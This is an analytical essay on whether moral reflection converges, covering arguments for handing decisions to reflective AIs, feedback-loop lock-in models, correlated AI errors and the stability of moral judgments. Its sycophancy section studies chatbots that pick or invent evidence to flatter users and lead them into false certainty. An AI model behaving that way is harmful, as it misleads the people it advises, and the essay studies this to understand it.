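Another reader doubted that better reasoning would lead everyone to the same values. People's opinions depend on the society they grow up in, which AI would help to build, and the AI would in turn learn from their opinions. The reader thought it would be astonishing if this process had a single stable outcome over several generations. Each step might look fine to the people alive at the time, yet the process could end with a population that has electrodes in its pleasure centres. As a tie-breaker, the reader suggested steering away from any change that would leave humans unable to survive as hunter-gatherers. This would rule out the electrodes, but people who could survive that way could still converge on cruelty.

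### Letting AIs do the reflecting

Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AIs should do the moral reflection and then make most high-stakes decisions themselves. He thinks AIs could in principle be more virtuous, smarter and faster than any human leader. He expects humans with an AI adviser to do worse than the AIs would, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, rarely change their behaviour, and an AI's most important advice would probably be the advice people liked least.

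The AIs would have to be willing to change their values in response to arguments. Bentham's Bulldog compares locking in present values to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. Values will change enormously over long periods anyway, so the choice is whether they change through careful reflection or shift toward whichever values spread best.

If there are moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog expects reflective AIs to find them, or get close, and build the best world they can. If there are none, the AIs should act like a parliament of the theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. In one example, half the seats go to totalists, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, 30% go to people who see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% go to people who think an extra life improves the world only if it is happy enough. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that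 this compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best world, and that a world guided by no particular values would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

The parliament makes the proposal less dependent on human convergence, since the AIs can compromise between people who still disagree. But somebody has to predict how many seats each theory gets. If a person could become either a totalist or a critic of totalism after reflection, depending on what they read first, there is no fact about which theory they should be counted under.

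The other branch requires AIs that can recognise moral facts. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, estimates about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, create AIs that answer the major questions of ethics correctly. One reason is that humans already know things nobody can directly check, such as that stars beyond the visible universe still exist, even though evolution never selected humans for philosophical knowledge. One plan is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and for the best of those AIs to grade the next generation. Another, from Carl Shulman, is to train superintelligent AIs with different ways of weighing evidence, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask the best performers about ethics.

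Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning might only make mistaken starting points more consistent, and that the ideal Kantian might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, grading AIs on skill would produce two highly skilled philosophers who disagreed. Shulman's plan also depends on the methods that work in forecasting or physics working in ethics, which Carlsmith gave reasons to doubt.

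Some people worry that reflection would make the AIs' values more systematic than anyone wants. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if rationality requires coherence, people should welcome the change, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy won't care about coherence. This reply overlooks the possibility that training makes an AI prefer systematic theories whether or not rationality requires coherence.

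Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to plan for several answers. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will be good according to a true, universal ethics if one exists. If not, Claude should follow a "basin of consensus" that would emerge from humanity's moral traditions as they grew in ways people endorsed. If neither exists, Claude should follow the ideals in Anthropic's own document, refined in ways that people committed to those ideals would endorse.

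### What convergence would have to achieve

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the most detailed case against counting on convergence. They ask whether people would reach "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence, meaning that most people with power would understand what makes the future good and want to bring that about, whatever it turns out to be. Convergence would fall short of this standard if everyone found the truth but ignored it, or if everyone eagerly followed the same mistaken theory.

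MacAskill and Moorhouse set such a demanding standard for convergence because they think only a narrow range of futures contains most of the value humanity could achieve. People who agreed about nearly everything could still lose most of that value because of a single disagreement. In the summary, Forethought calls such convergence "pretty unlikely", even if nothing stops people from acting on what they learn. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will have 5–10% of the value it could have. That estimate already allows for trade between groups with different values, which requires much less agreement.

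### Why today's agreement is weak evidence

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. These things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what they are for. Suppose one person thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, and another thinks that lives go well when people get what they want. Both will support early improvements such as hospitals. But Forethought suggests that with far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second might find this worthless.

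The example assumes that neither person changes their mind before reaching the fork. If better reasoning showed that one of their theories was wrong, they might never reach it. So the example explains why current agreement is poor evidence for convergence, but it isn't evidence for divergence.

People also have practical reasons to conform. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after the Second World War. Most people now consider these changes improvements, but better arguments were not their only cause.

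The broader history of moral progress is more promising evidence of convergence, though it has other possible explanations. Attitudes to slavery, women and civil rights have changed greatly, and so many people now value democracy that most dictatorships pretend to be democratic. If this happened because people became wiser and better educated, AI might continue the trend. But Forethought points out that people who grew up with modern values will tend to think history has been heading in the right direction. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might now think the same about authoritarian values. Liberal values may also have spread because they help post-industrial economies grow, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. It also isn't clear that values are converging now. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), whose study Forethought cites but has not vetted,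 found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on matters such as divorce and homosexuality grew over 40 years.

Past moral progress often depended on people who could speak up for themselves. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't campaign for better treatment. Future digital minds might not want to, if their makers designed them to enjoy servitude. An AI adviser could speak for both groups, but this would help only if its users listened.

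### Advice that people would not take

Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer suspects that after countless years of earnest reflection they would no longer see any justification for putting their partner's interests above a stranger's, and would spend the money differently, but most people in this position would still buy the present.

People can also limit what they let an AI question. An environmentalist might ask an AI to work out the best way to live without ever questioning environmentalism. The AI could then correct many of the environmentalist's errors about forests and fisheries without bringing their values any closer to those of someone whose AI starts from a religion. Others would not consult their reflective selves at all, because they find the idea senseless or find those selves alien. Carlsmith raises the related worry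 that the reasons for not trusting an AI's reflective values may also apply to the reflective values of other humans.

A reflective self could try to explain its reasons, but Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that one conversation would be enough, but less reason to doubt that an AI could explain the reasons gradually over several years, starting with why the priest wouldn't want a rival to read his letters.

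Some people expect wealth to make up for weak altruistic motivation. A person can use only so many houses, so someone a million times richer than today's rich might spend nearly everything on altruistic projects. Forethought estimates that billionaires currently give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of the income they could draw from their wealth without reducing it. Donations are a larger share of what they actually spend, because they reinvest much of that income. But people may also have unlimited selfish desires, such as collecting galaxies.

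### If there are moral facts

Forethought agrees that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true. But the correct view would probably seem very weird to most people, and they might not want to act on it. Philosophers called internalists think that believing an act is wrong necessarily makes a person more averse to it. If they are right, people may prefer not to learn the moral truth, much as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think that a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong without becoming more averse to it. In that case, everyone could learn the moral truth without changing how they act.

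The argument about avoidance has a gap. People can deliberately avoid a truth only if they suspect what it is, and the stranger the truth, the less likely they are to suspect it. An AI could also lead them to it through a series of questions that each seemed harmless.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that the facts themselves would give people a reason to care. If something is objectively worth caring about, your ideally reflective self would care about it, so you should too, just as you should put down a drink that your better-informed self knows is poisoned. But the drinker already wants to live, whereas someone who learns that they ought to have an entirely new aim may have no existing desire that this information serves. A reason that doesn't motivate them won't bring their values closer to anyone else's.

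### If there are none

If there are no mind-independent moral facts, people can't converge by discovering them. Their idealized values may still be the same, but Forethought doubts it because ethics has so many "free parameters", or settings that the arguments don't determine. Two people who both become classical utilitarians and want to maximise pleasure still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. People who also value other things must decide how much of one is worth giving up for another.

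Idealization leaves some choices open, such as how far people are willing to move from their present values. Even if everyone made the same choices, they might not reach the same values, since Freivogel's simulated agents all used the same weights and still mostly ended up with different views.

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* shows how many positions lie between universal agreement and chaos. Each implies a rough forecast:

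| If this is true | Expect this after reflection |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover and follow them | Nearly universal convergence |
| Such facts exist, but they motivate only part of each mind | Shared moral values alongside personal ones |
| There are no such facts, but there is a right way to turn feelings and drives into consistent preferences | One method, with results that depend on the person |
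| There is no right method, but each person's reflection settles in one place | Stable conclusions that may be idiosyncratic |
| Even one person's reflection can settle in different places | Path dependence |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | No particular forecast |

In the fifth case, the result could depend on whether someone had a cup of coffee before they started, or on which philosophical argument they encountered first. Wei Dai considers all six cases plausible and places Yudkowsky closest to the third or perhaps the fourth. Yudkowsky expects humans to share moral conclusions that aliens would probably neither discover nor care about.

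That position is hard to rule out, because anti-realism doesn't imply divergence. Nearly everyone dislikes the smell of rotting meat because people have similar noses, not because they discovered a mind-independent fact about smells. People also have similar moral feelings, such as sympathy for a child in pain and resentment of cheats, and reflection might develop these feelings in similar ways. Assadi also allows for this, but considers it less likely than convergence on moral facts.

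Similar psychology can also divide people. Two parents who each love their own child most have the same kind of feeling, and will compete for the last place at a good school. Predicting whether they would come to agree requires knowing whether reflection makes people more impartial or better at defending their own side, a psychological question that anti-realism leaves open.

Forethought's stronger reply is that shared human preferences are far too imprecise to settle every free parameter, so two people would be very unlikely to choose the same option from an astronomical number. This is convincing if the two must agree on the best possible use of a galaxy. But they could disagree about which computations produce the finest experiences and still agree on nearly everything that a present-day parliament votes on. Shared psychology could therefore produce the agreement that most people want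 from moral deliberation, but far less than Forethought thinks a near-best future requires. People might also come to share less of their psychology over time, if some choose to stay human and others redesign their minds.

Forethought concludes that convergence among humans alone is less plausible than either very little convergence or broad convergence that includes aliens and AIs, because anything precise enough to lead all humans to the same values would probably lead other minds to them too. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting mainly as though broad convergence is true, because efforts to improve the future would achieve more if it were. This may be a sensible bet, but it doesn't make broad convergence more likely.

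### A random walk, with and without a pull

Forethought compares reflection to walking. If two people leave the same spot in directions that differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. People today have done very little moral reflection, so they may have walked only the first 10 metres.

Forethought also depicts reflection as a partly random walk. As a simple example, suppose a person's moral view is a position on a line, starting at 0, and each step of reflection moves it one unit up or down with equal probability. Each step adds 1 to the variance, so the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is the square root of the number of steps. It is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000.

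Now suppose that good arguments pull everyone 10% of the way back to 0 before each step. The pull multiplies the variance, V, by 0.9 squared, or 0.81, and the step then adds 1. The spread stops growing when V = 0.81V + 1, which gives a variance of about 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. It nearly reaches this level within 20 steps. The pull also shrinks initial differences. If two people start 20 units apart, their expected positions will be only about 2 units apart after 22 steps.

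| Pull per step | Spread after 100 steps | Spread after 10,000 steps | What remains of a starting gap of 20 after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.3 | Almost nothing |

Even a 1% pull, which nobody would notice in a single conversation, eventually stops people from drifting further apart. The walking comparison therefore can't show that long reflection leads to divergence. It assumes that nothing pulls people together, and the two sides disagree about whether anything does.

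There may also be several pulls. Suppose there are attracting points at −20 and 20, and the nearer one pulls each person 10% of the way toward it at each step. Two people who start almost in agreement, at −1 and 1, will end up around 40 units apart. Neither can cross to the other side, because beyond 10 units from an attracting point the pull is stronger than any single step. Someone who starts at exactly 0 will go toward whichever point their first step favors, so even the cup of coffee could decide where they end up. If the points were at −3 and 3 instead, people would cross back and forth, and after enough steps it would be hard to guess where anyone had started.

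### What would set the number and strength of the pulls

Whether people move toward one set of values or several depends partly on how many kinds of AI adviser they use. If a billion people consult one model that steers them all in the same direction, they may converge whether or not the model is right. Forethought expects people to have AI advisers with different training and personalities, which could lead them toward several different sets of values. If people choose advisers that share their worldview, their starting values will determine which set they move toward.

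A flattering AI pulls each user back towards their own starting values. With a 10% pull, people would rarely move far from where they started, and two people who started 20 units apart would stay about 20 units apart on average. A researcher who studied only one of them over repeated conversations would find very stable results.

The strength of the pull depends on how often people ask for moral advice, how much they trust it, and whether they still accept it a month later. Its direction depends on why they accept it. An AI that corrects a false statistic pulls people towards a view that other well-informed advisers should also support, whereas one that persuades through fluency could pull them anywhere. An AI that answers the same question differently on different days also makes the random steps larger. With the same 10% pull, doubling the size of the steps doubles the final spread, to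 about 4.6.

Comparing AIs that different people built could help show whether convergence on the same values is more than a shared bias. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before handing over power. That would make it harder for one company to promote its own values, but the models may have learned from much of the same text and could all make the same mistake. Agreement would be more convincing if researchers gave several AIs opposing moral views, let them reflect separately, and found that they still reached the same values.

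The calculations also keep the attracting points fixed. If companies train their models on how users respond, users will also move the points they are being pulled toward.

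## Mathematical models and simulations of people learning with AI

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how users and an AI adviser influence each other. The AI learns from what users say, users adjust their views after consulting it, and the AI then learns from the adjusted views. Everyone in the model is trying to find one correct answer, so the model can show both whether people end up agreeing and whether they end up right.

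### The loop between users and one AI

Suppose N agents, one AI and N − 1 users, want to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every agent makes a new observation that is noisy but right on average. Each agent keeps a private estimate, which is the plain average of its own observations, and an overall estimate, which also includes what it has heard from others. Agents share only the overall estimate.

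Agents weight each estimate by its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which measures how much evidence supports it. If one observation has a precision of 1, the average of ten has a precision of 10. Agents also multiply the precision of any estimate they hear by their trust in its source. Suppose a user's ten observations average 6, and the AI reports an estimate of 8 with a precision of 100. A user whose trust in the AI is 0.1 gives this report the same weight as ten observations, so their combined estimate is 7, with a precision of 20.

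For all agents at once, write p for private precision, m for the private average, q for overall precision and v for the overall estimate. The update rule is then:

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

v(t+1) q(t+1) = m(t+1) p(t+1) + W [v(t) q(t)]

Products such as v q pair each agent's estimate with that agent's own precision. W is the trust matrix, in which each row shows how much one agent trusts the others. With one AI and three users, it looks like this:

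| | AI | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. The remaining zeros mean users never talk to one another.

In this model, users and the AI mistakenly treat each other's opinions as independent evidence. The AI's report to a user already contains what that user told it earlier, and the AI helped to form the users' opinions. On each trip from the users to the AI and back, λ₁ discounts the users' earlier confidence, the AI adds up N − 1 such contributions, and λ₂ discounts the total. The trip therefore multiplies earlier confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The repeated contribution of each observation shrinks with every trip if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

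With N = 101 and trust of 0.09 in each direction, the number is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. With trust of 0.12 it is 1.44, and an early error freezes. The update rule gives these precisions for a single user, starting from no evidence:

| Round | Observations made by all 101 agents | One user's precision, trust 0.09 | One user's precision, trust 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
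| 10 | 1,010 | 25 | 60 |
| 30 | 3,030 | 125 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 5,050 | 238 | 149,000 |

The number of observations grows by 101 per round. At the higher level of trust, each user's confidence eventually grows by about 20% per round, which is faster than the evidence accumulates. By round 50, each user is as confident as if they had seen 149,000 observations, although only 5,050 exist. The user's own 50 observations make up about 0.03% of those 149,000, so one more has little effect, however surprising it is.

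The earliest observations have been through the loop the most times. Those from the first ten rounds keep 84% of the weight even if the agents never stop observing. At the lower level of trust, every round eventually carries about the same weight.

### How wrong the frozen belief is

As printed, the theorem in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* is that above the threshold the private average has no chance of converging on the truth. This can't be the intended claim, because an average of independent observations approaches the truth whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix tracks the error in the *overall* estimate, and the result makes sense for that. So a user who recorded their own observations and looked only at those would still converge on the truth.

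The error in the "false belief" can also be small. In the example with trust of 0.12, a hundred people and an AI pool roughly ten rounds of observations before their estimate settles, and most of the noise has cancelled by then. The update rule implies a typical final error of about 4% of the noise in a single observation. But users are far too confident in the estimate. By round 50, the typical error is about 15 times as large as they think it is, and it will never shrink.

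A bias that everyone shares at the start would not cancel out this way. If most early users belonged to one religion or country, the loop could lock in their view and leave later users with little influence.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 101 agents, trust between the AI and each user only has to exceed 0.1 in each direction. With a million users, trust of about 0.001 would be enough. In a footnote, they concede that people tend to trust each source less as groups grow, since a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI treated all its users together as no better informed than one person, its trust in each user (λ₁) would be 1/(N − 1). Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than themselves (λ₂ > 1). The number of users therefore matters less than whether the AI treats a million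 similar opinions as a million pieces of evidence.

An extension of the theorem covers users who trust the AI to different degrees. It multiplies each user's trust in the AI by the AI's trust in them, then adds up the results. Lock-in follows if the sum stays above 1 by some margin and trust changes slowly enough. The result doesn't cover a sudden loss of trust, such as one after a scandal.

### What the model leaves out

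In the model, there is one true answer, users never talk to each other, and nobody checks the AI against an outside source. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion would counteract lock-in, but they do not say how strongly.

The first assumption, that there is a shared answer, causes the most trouble for moral questions. Suppose instead that each user's observations reveal what that user would value on reflection. Even at trust of 0.09, which counts as a success in the original model, only 18% of a user's overall estimate comes from their own observations in the long run. The other 82% comes from other users and the AI. Two people whose own reflection would have left them 10 points apart end up about 1.7 points apart. At trust of 0.12, the gap disappears.

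So the model predicts convergence between people on both sides of the threshold. If there is a moral truth and people's intuitions are noisy evidence of it, moderate trust makes this convergence good. If values are personal, the same convergence is drift, since each person moves only because they mistakenly believe the AI's report is evidence about their own values.

Keeping AI-written text out of the training data wouldn't break the feedback loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that the people who write the remaining text may have already changed their views after consulting an AI. A company could therefore still train a new model on opinions that its last model had shaped.

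### A hundred simulated agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 agents and the authority they consulted. The agents believed the authority was an expert, but it took its opinions from them. After each consultation, the agent stated its updated belief in fewer than ten words.

The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. They were whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is great for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. Another model placed each belief on a scale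 from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

After 200 rounds, diversity had fallen on all four topics, and the agents' beliefs had clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two groups, with an average near 0.5, and ended close together around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

The published transcripts show how little it took to change an agent's view. One agent initially thought Ginsburg's pride had damaged her legacy. After hearing that the authority thought her decision showed resilience and dedication, the agent said that her resilience justified staying, though it had learned no new facts about her. Another agent heard the authority repeat the agent's own opinion word for word and called this the authority's "confirmation", which is the same double counting that occurs in the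 mathematical model.

The loss of diversity is stronger evidence for the model than the extremity of the opinions. The agents had instructions not to call anything a complex issue and to take an unambiguous stance, which must have pushed them away from the middle. GPT-4.1 Nano also played every agent and the authority, so the agents may have moved towards an opinion it already tended to express. Comparing these runs with others in which the authority held a fixed view and did not learn from the agents would help to separate this explanation from the model's. The agents also never encountered new evidence, so the simulation doesn't show that their agreement would have survived it.

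An earlier simulation with such a design gave a misleading result. Simulated users questioned an AI tutor and then added to a shared list of 100 statements, which the tutor also read. In two of the three runs, a single subject took over the list: research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. However, the program cut the list back to 100 items after every round. When Qiu and colleagues removed this limit, this lock-in disappeared. They reported the failure and changed the design. They also looked for a loss of diversity in real chat logs, where many more things were changing at once.

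### When users also talk to each other

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models users who influence each other, rather than isolated users. Each person starts with one noisy observation, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of their contacts' beliefs and an AI's output. The AI averages everyone's beliefs, mixes the result with its own previous output, and broadcasts it to everyone.

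In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, everyone ends up with the same belief under mild conditions, with or without the AI. So if the model is right, you can't tell from a society's convergence whether its AI helped. Acemoglu and colleagues instead measure how far the final consensus is from the simple average of everyone's first observations, which is the best estimate the group could have made.

Even without AI, that distance is usually above zero because people listen mostly to their own group. Suppose a majority is twice the size of a minority, and people are four times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. The majority makes up 67% of the population but has 75% of the influence on the consensus in the model. An AI trained mainly on the majority makes this worse. With these group sizes, it certainly does once the majority has more than 80% of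 the training weight.

Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately segregated. If they mix freely, it overcorrects, and if they hardly mix at all, the AI amplifies the minority's errors. Choosing the right weight requires knowing who talks to whom and how much each group relies on AI, which nobody knows precisely. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if the AI updates slowly enough, some range of training weights improves accuracy across many possible societies. No such range exists if the AI updates too quickly, because it keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced.

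The model can also include several specialised AIs, each trained on the people with first-hand knowledge of one topic and trusted most by those people. The consensus is then more accurate on every topic than it would be without AI. Replacing the specialised AIs with a single general one makes the consensus less accurate on at least one topic.

The result is harder to apply to ethics, where people disagree about who has first-hand knowledge. Nurses know a great deal about dying patients, but it isn't obvious that this makes them better informed about whether euthanasia is wrong. Even an anti-realist can still interpret the measure of accuracy as a measure of influence. The simple average gives every person's starting view equal weight, so the distance from it shows how unequally people have influenced the outcome. A society could converge completely on values that mostly came from one group.

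### A chatbot that chooses which facts to mention

A single user can also develop false beliefs without a feedback loop involving other people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and whose only mistake is to assume that the chatbot picks what to mention at random.

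The user starts out 50% confident in a claim that happens to be true. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, siding with the claim as often as their current confidence suggests.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. The chatbot mentions one item. With some probability, the sycophancy rate, it picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks an item at random and reports it truthfully.
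4. The user updates.

Each item changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so someone who starts at 50% needs twelve more items on one side than on the other to become 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10%, and at 100% it happened in half the conversations. A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled fewer users than one that invented it to please them, so false statements alone don't explain all the harm.

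The chatbot agrees with whatever the user happens to say first and has no view of its own to promote. Its agreement makes the user slightly more likely to say the same thing again. Because of this path dependence, two users with the same starting belief and the same reasoning ability can become certain of opposite things.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove that when a chatbot generates examples as though the user's current hypothesis were true, each rational user becomes more certain, but the population's average belief doesn't change. If everyone begins 60% confident in one view, the average stays at 60%, while the population gradually splits into 60% who are sure of that view and 40% who are sure of its rival. In their experiment with a number puzzle, 5.9% of people using an ordinary chatbot found the hidden rule, compared with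 29.5% of those given examples chosen without regard to their guesses.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could mention only real evidence. It still caused spirals, though fewer. Each round of the model has two pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so at least one supports it 64% of the time. A completely sycophantic but truthful chatbot can therefore support a mistaken user in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Once the user's confidence in the truth falls below about 29%, more conversation tends to lower it further.

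This applies directly to moral questions. Suppose someone wonders whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother, who never repaid a loan but visited them every day in hospital. A chatbot might mention only the loan when they sound angry and only the hospital visits when they sound guilty. As with the egoist novel, there is no false claim to correct, so the person would have to learn what the chatbot left out.

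Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how sycophantic it was. Spirals became much rarer, but at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50% they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spirals became less common because extreme flattery is easy to notice. For these suspicious users, the truthful sycophant was *more* dangerous than the one that invented things, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

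The simulated user reasons better than real people do, but is also more isolated. Real people have friends, newspapers and second thoughts, and a few impartial sources would weaken the spiral. The model also treats the claim as either true or false. If there were no fact about whether the user should have cut off their brother, neither final certainty would be a mistake, but it would still be troubling that which one the user reached depended on their mood in the first few minutes.

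### Many people with similar advisers

Sycophancy pushes people's views apart because the AI adapts to each user's views. Sharing one adviser brings people's views together and makes their errors correlated.

Suppose 100 people each estimate something with independent errors, typically of size 1. The average of their estimates is typically off by only 0.1, because most of the errors cancel. Each person then consults the same AI, which also has a typical error of 1, and moves halfway to its answer. Each person's typical error falls to about 0.7, so everyone has good reason to use the AI. But the typical error of the group's average rises to about 0.5, because every answer now includes half of the AI's error, which averaging can't cancel. The differences between people's estimates also halve. Someone who measured only individual accuracy and agreement would therefore conclude that the AI had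 helped.

Condorcet's jury theorem says that when voters choose between two options, and each is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be correct in larger groups and almost always correct in very large ones. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can reduce or even reverse this advantage. Suppose someone asks 14 AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 14 are wrong is about 1 in 20 million. In simulations with artificial data, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) finds that this chance rises to about 1 in 2,000 when the correlation is 0.2, and about 1 in 70 when it is 0.5. Unanimous advice is still evidence that the answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

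Real models do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would match only a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same tendency, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

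In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.77, three equally good advisers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above 1.3. The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, and all three models share the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any meaningful opinion. The multiple-choice studies avoid this problem because they count matching wrong answers.

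Shared errors do harm only if people adopt them. Spiro looked at 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched and, after adjusting for the general movement towards the truth, found no clear sign that human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also skilled and more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

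Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call the broader danger a "monoculture of advice". They expect it to depend on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how much each model adapts to its user, and how often people act on the advice. Adapting to the user would make advice more varied, but an AI that adapts by agreeing would lead each user further into their own errors instead of leading many users into the same one.

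None of the studies of shared errors tested moral advice, which may be less uniform. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen in which models agreed little with one another about everyday moral dilemmas. If that still holds, people who asked several models would at least discover disagreements they might never notice if they relied on one.

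## How moral judgments change under reflection without AI

To tell whether an AI has changed someone's moral views, a researcher has to know how much those views would have changed without it. People frequently revise their moral judgments, sometimes for good reasons but often without being able to say why.

### The same question a few days later

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight characteristics described each patient, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout reshuffled to make them harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

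On average, between 6% and 20% of people's answers to a repeated pair differed from the answer they usually gave. The rate was lowest when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight characteristics, and higher when the advantages were evenly split. Twenty per cent is high, because this measure can't exceed 50% and someone who tossed a coin each of the six times they saw a pair across three sessions would average only about 34%.

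Keswani and colleagues count a change as legitimate if it comes from further reflection or new values, and as arbitrary if it comes from causes such as tiredness or inattention. They found it very hard to tell the two apart. They used each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave to each characteristic. About half the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. These people might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have got bored and started taking shortcuts. Another 153 people contradicted themselves more than most and seemed to change their weights from session to session. But erratic answers produce different estimates each time even if the person's values stay the same, because each estimate rests on only 60 choices.

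Changes in a person's moral judgments make it harder to build an AI that acts on their values. Keswani and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict people's choices. For one kind, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the most consistent group. Predictions for those 153 also generally got worse as more time passed after the session that supplied the training data. A developer could use a person's earlier answers, their later ones or an average, and which is right depends on why the person changed. Choices alone don't reveal why, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

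*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked about reasons as well as judgments. Its 288 participants, mostly British, rated six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, then rated them again about a week later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, typically by about two points on a seven-point scale, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. More than half of the participants reversed at least one judgment. Among the changes that stayed on one side, 45% were towards the extreme, close to what chance would produce, so there was no sign that a week's delay generally entrenched people's views.

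Few of the changes seem to have come from reasons. After a third round, only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People who changed an answer between the first two rounds were also more likely to change it again by the third, whereas a considered change of mind should usually last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that some people may have forgotten their reasons and some may have clicked carelessly. If the ratings reflect what people thought, most of the changes were drift that occurred without AI.

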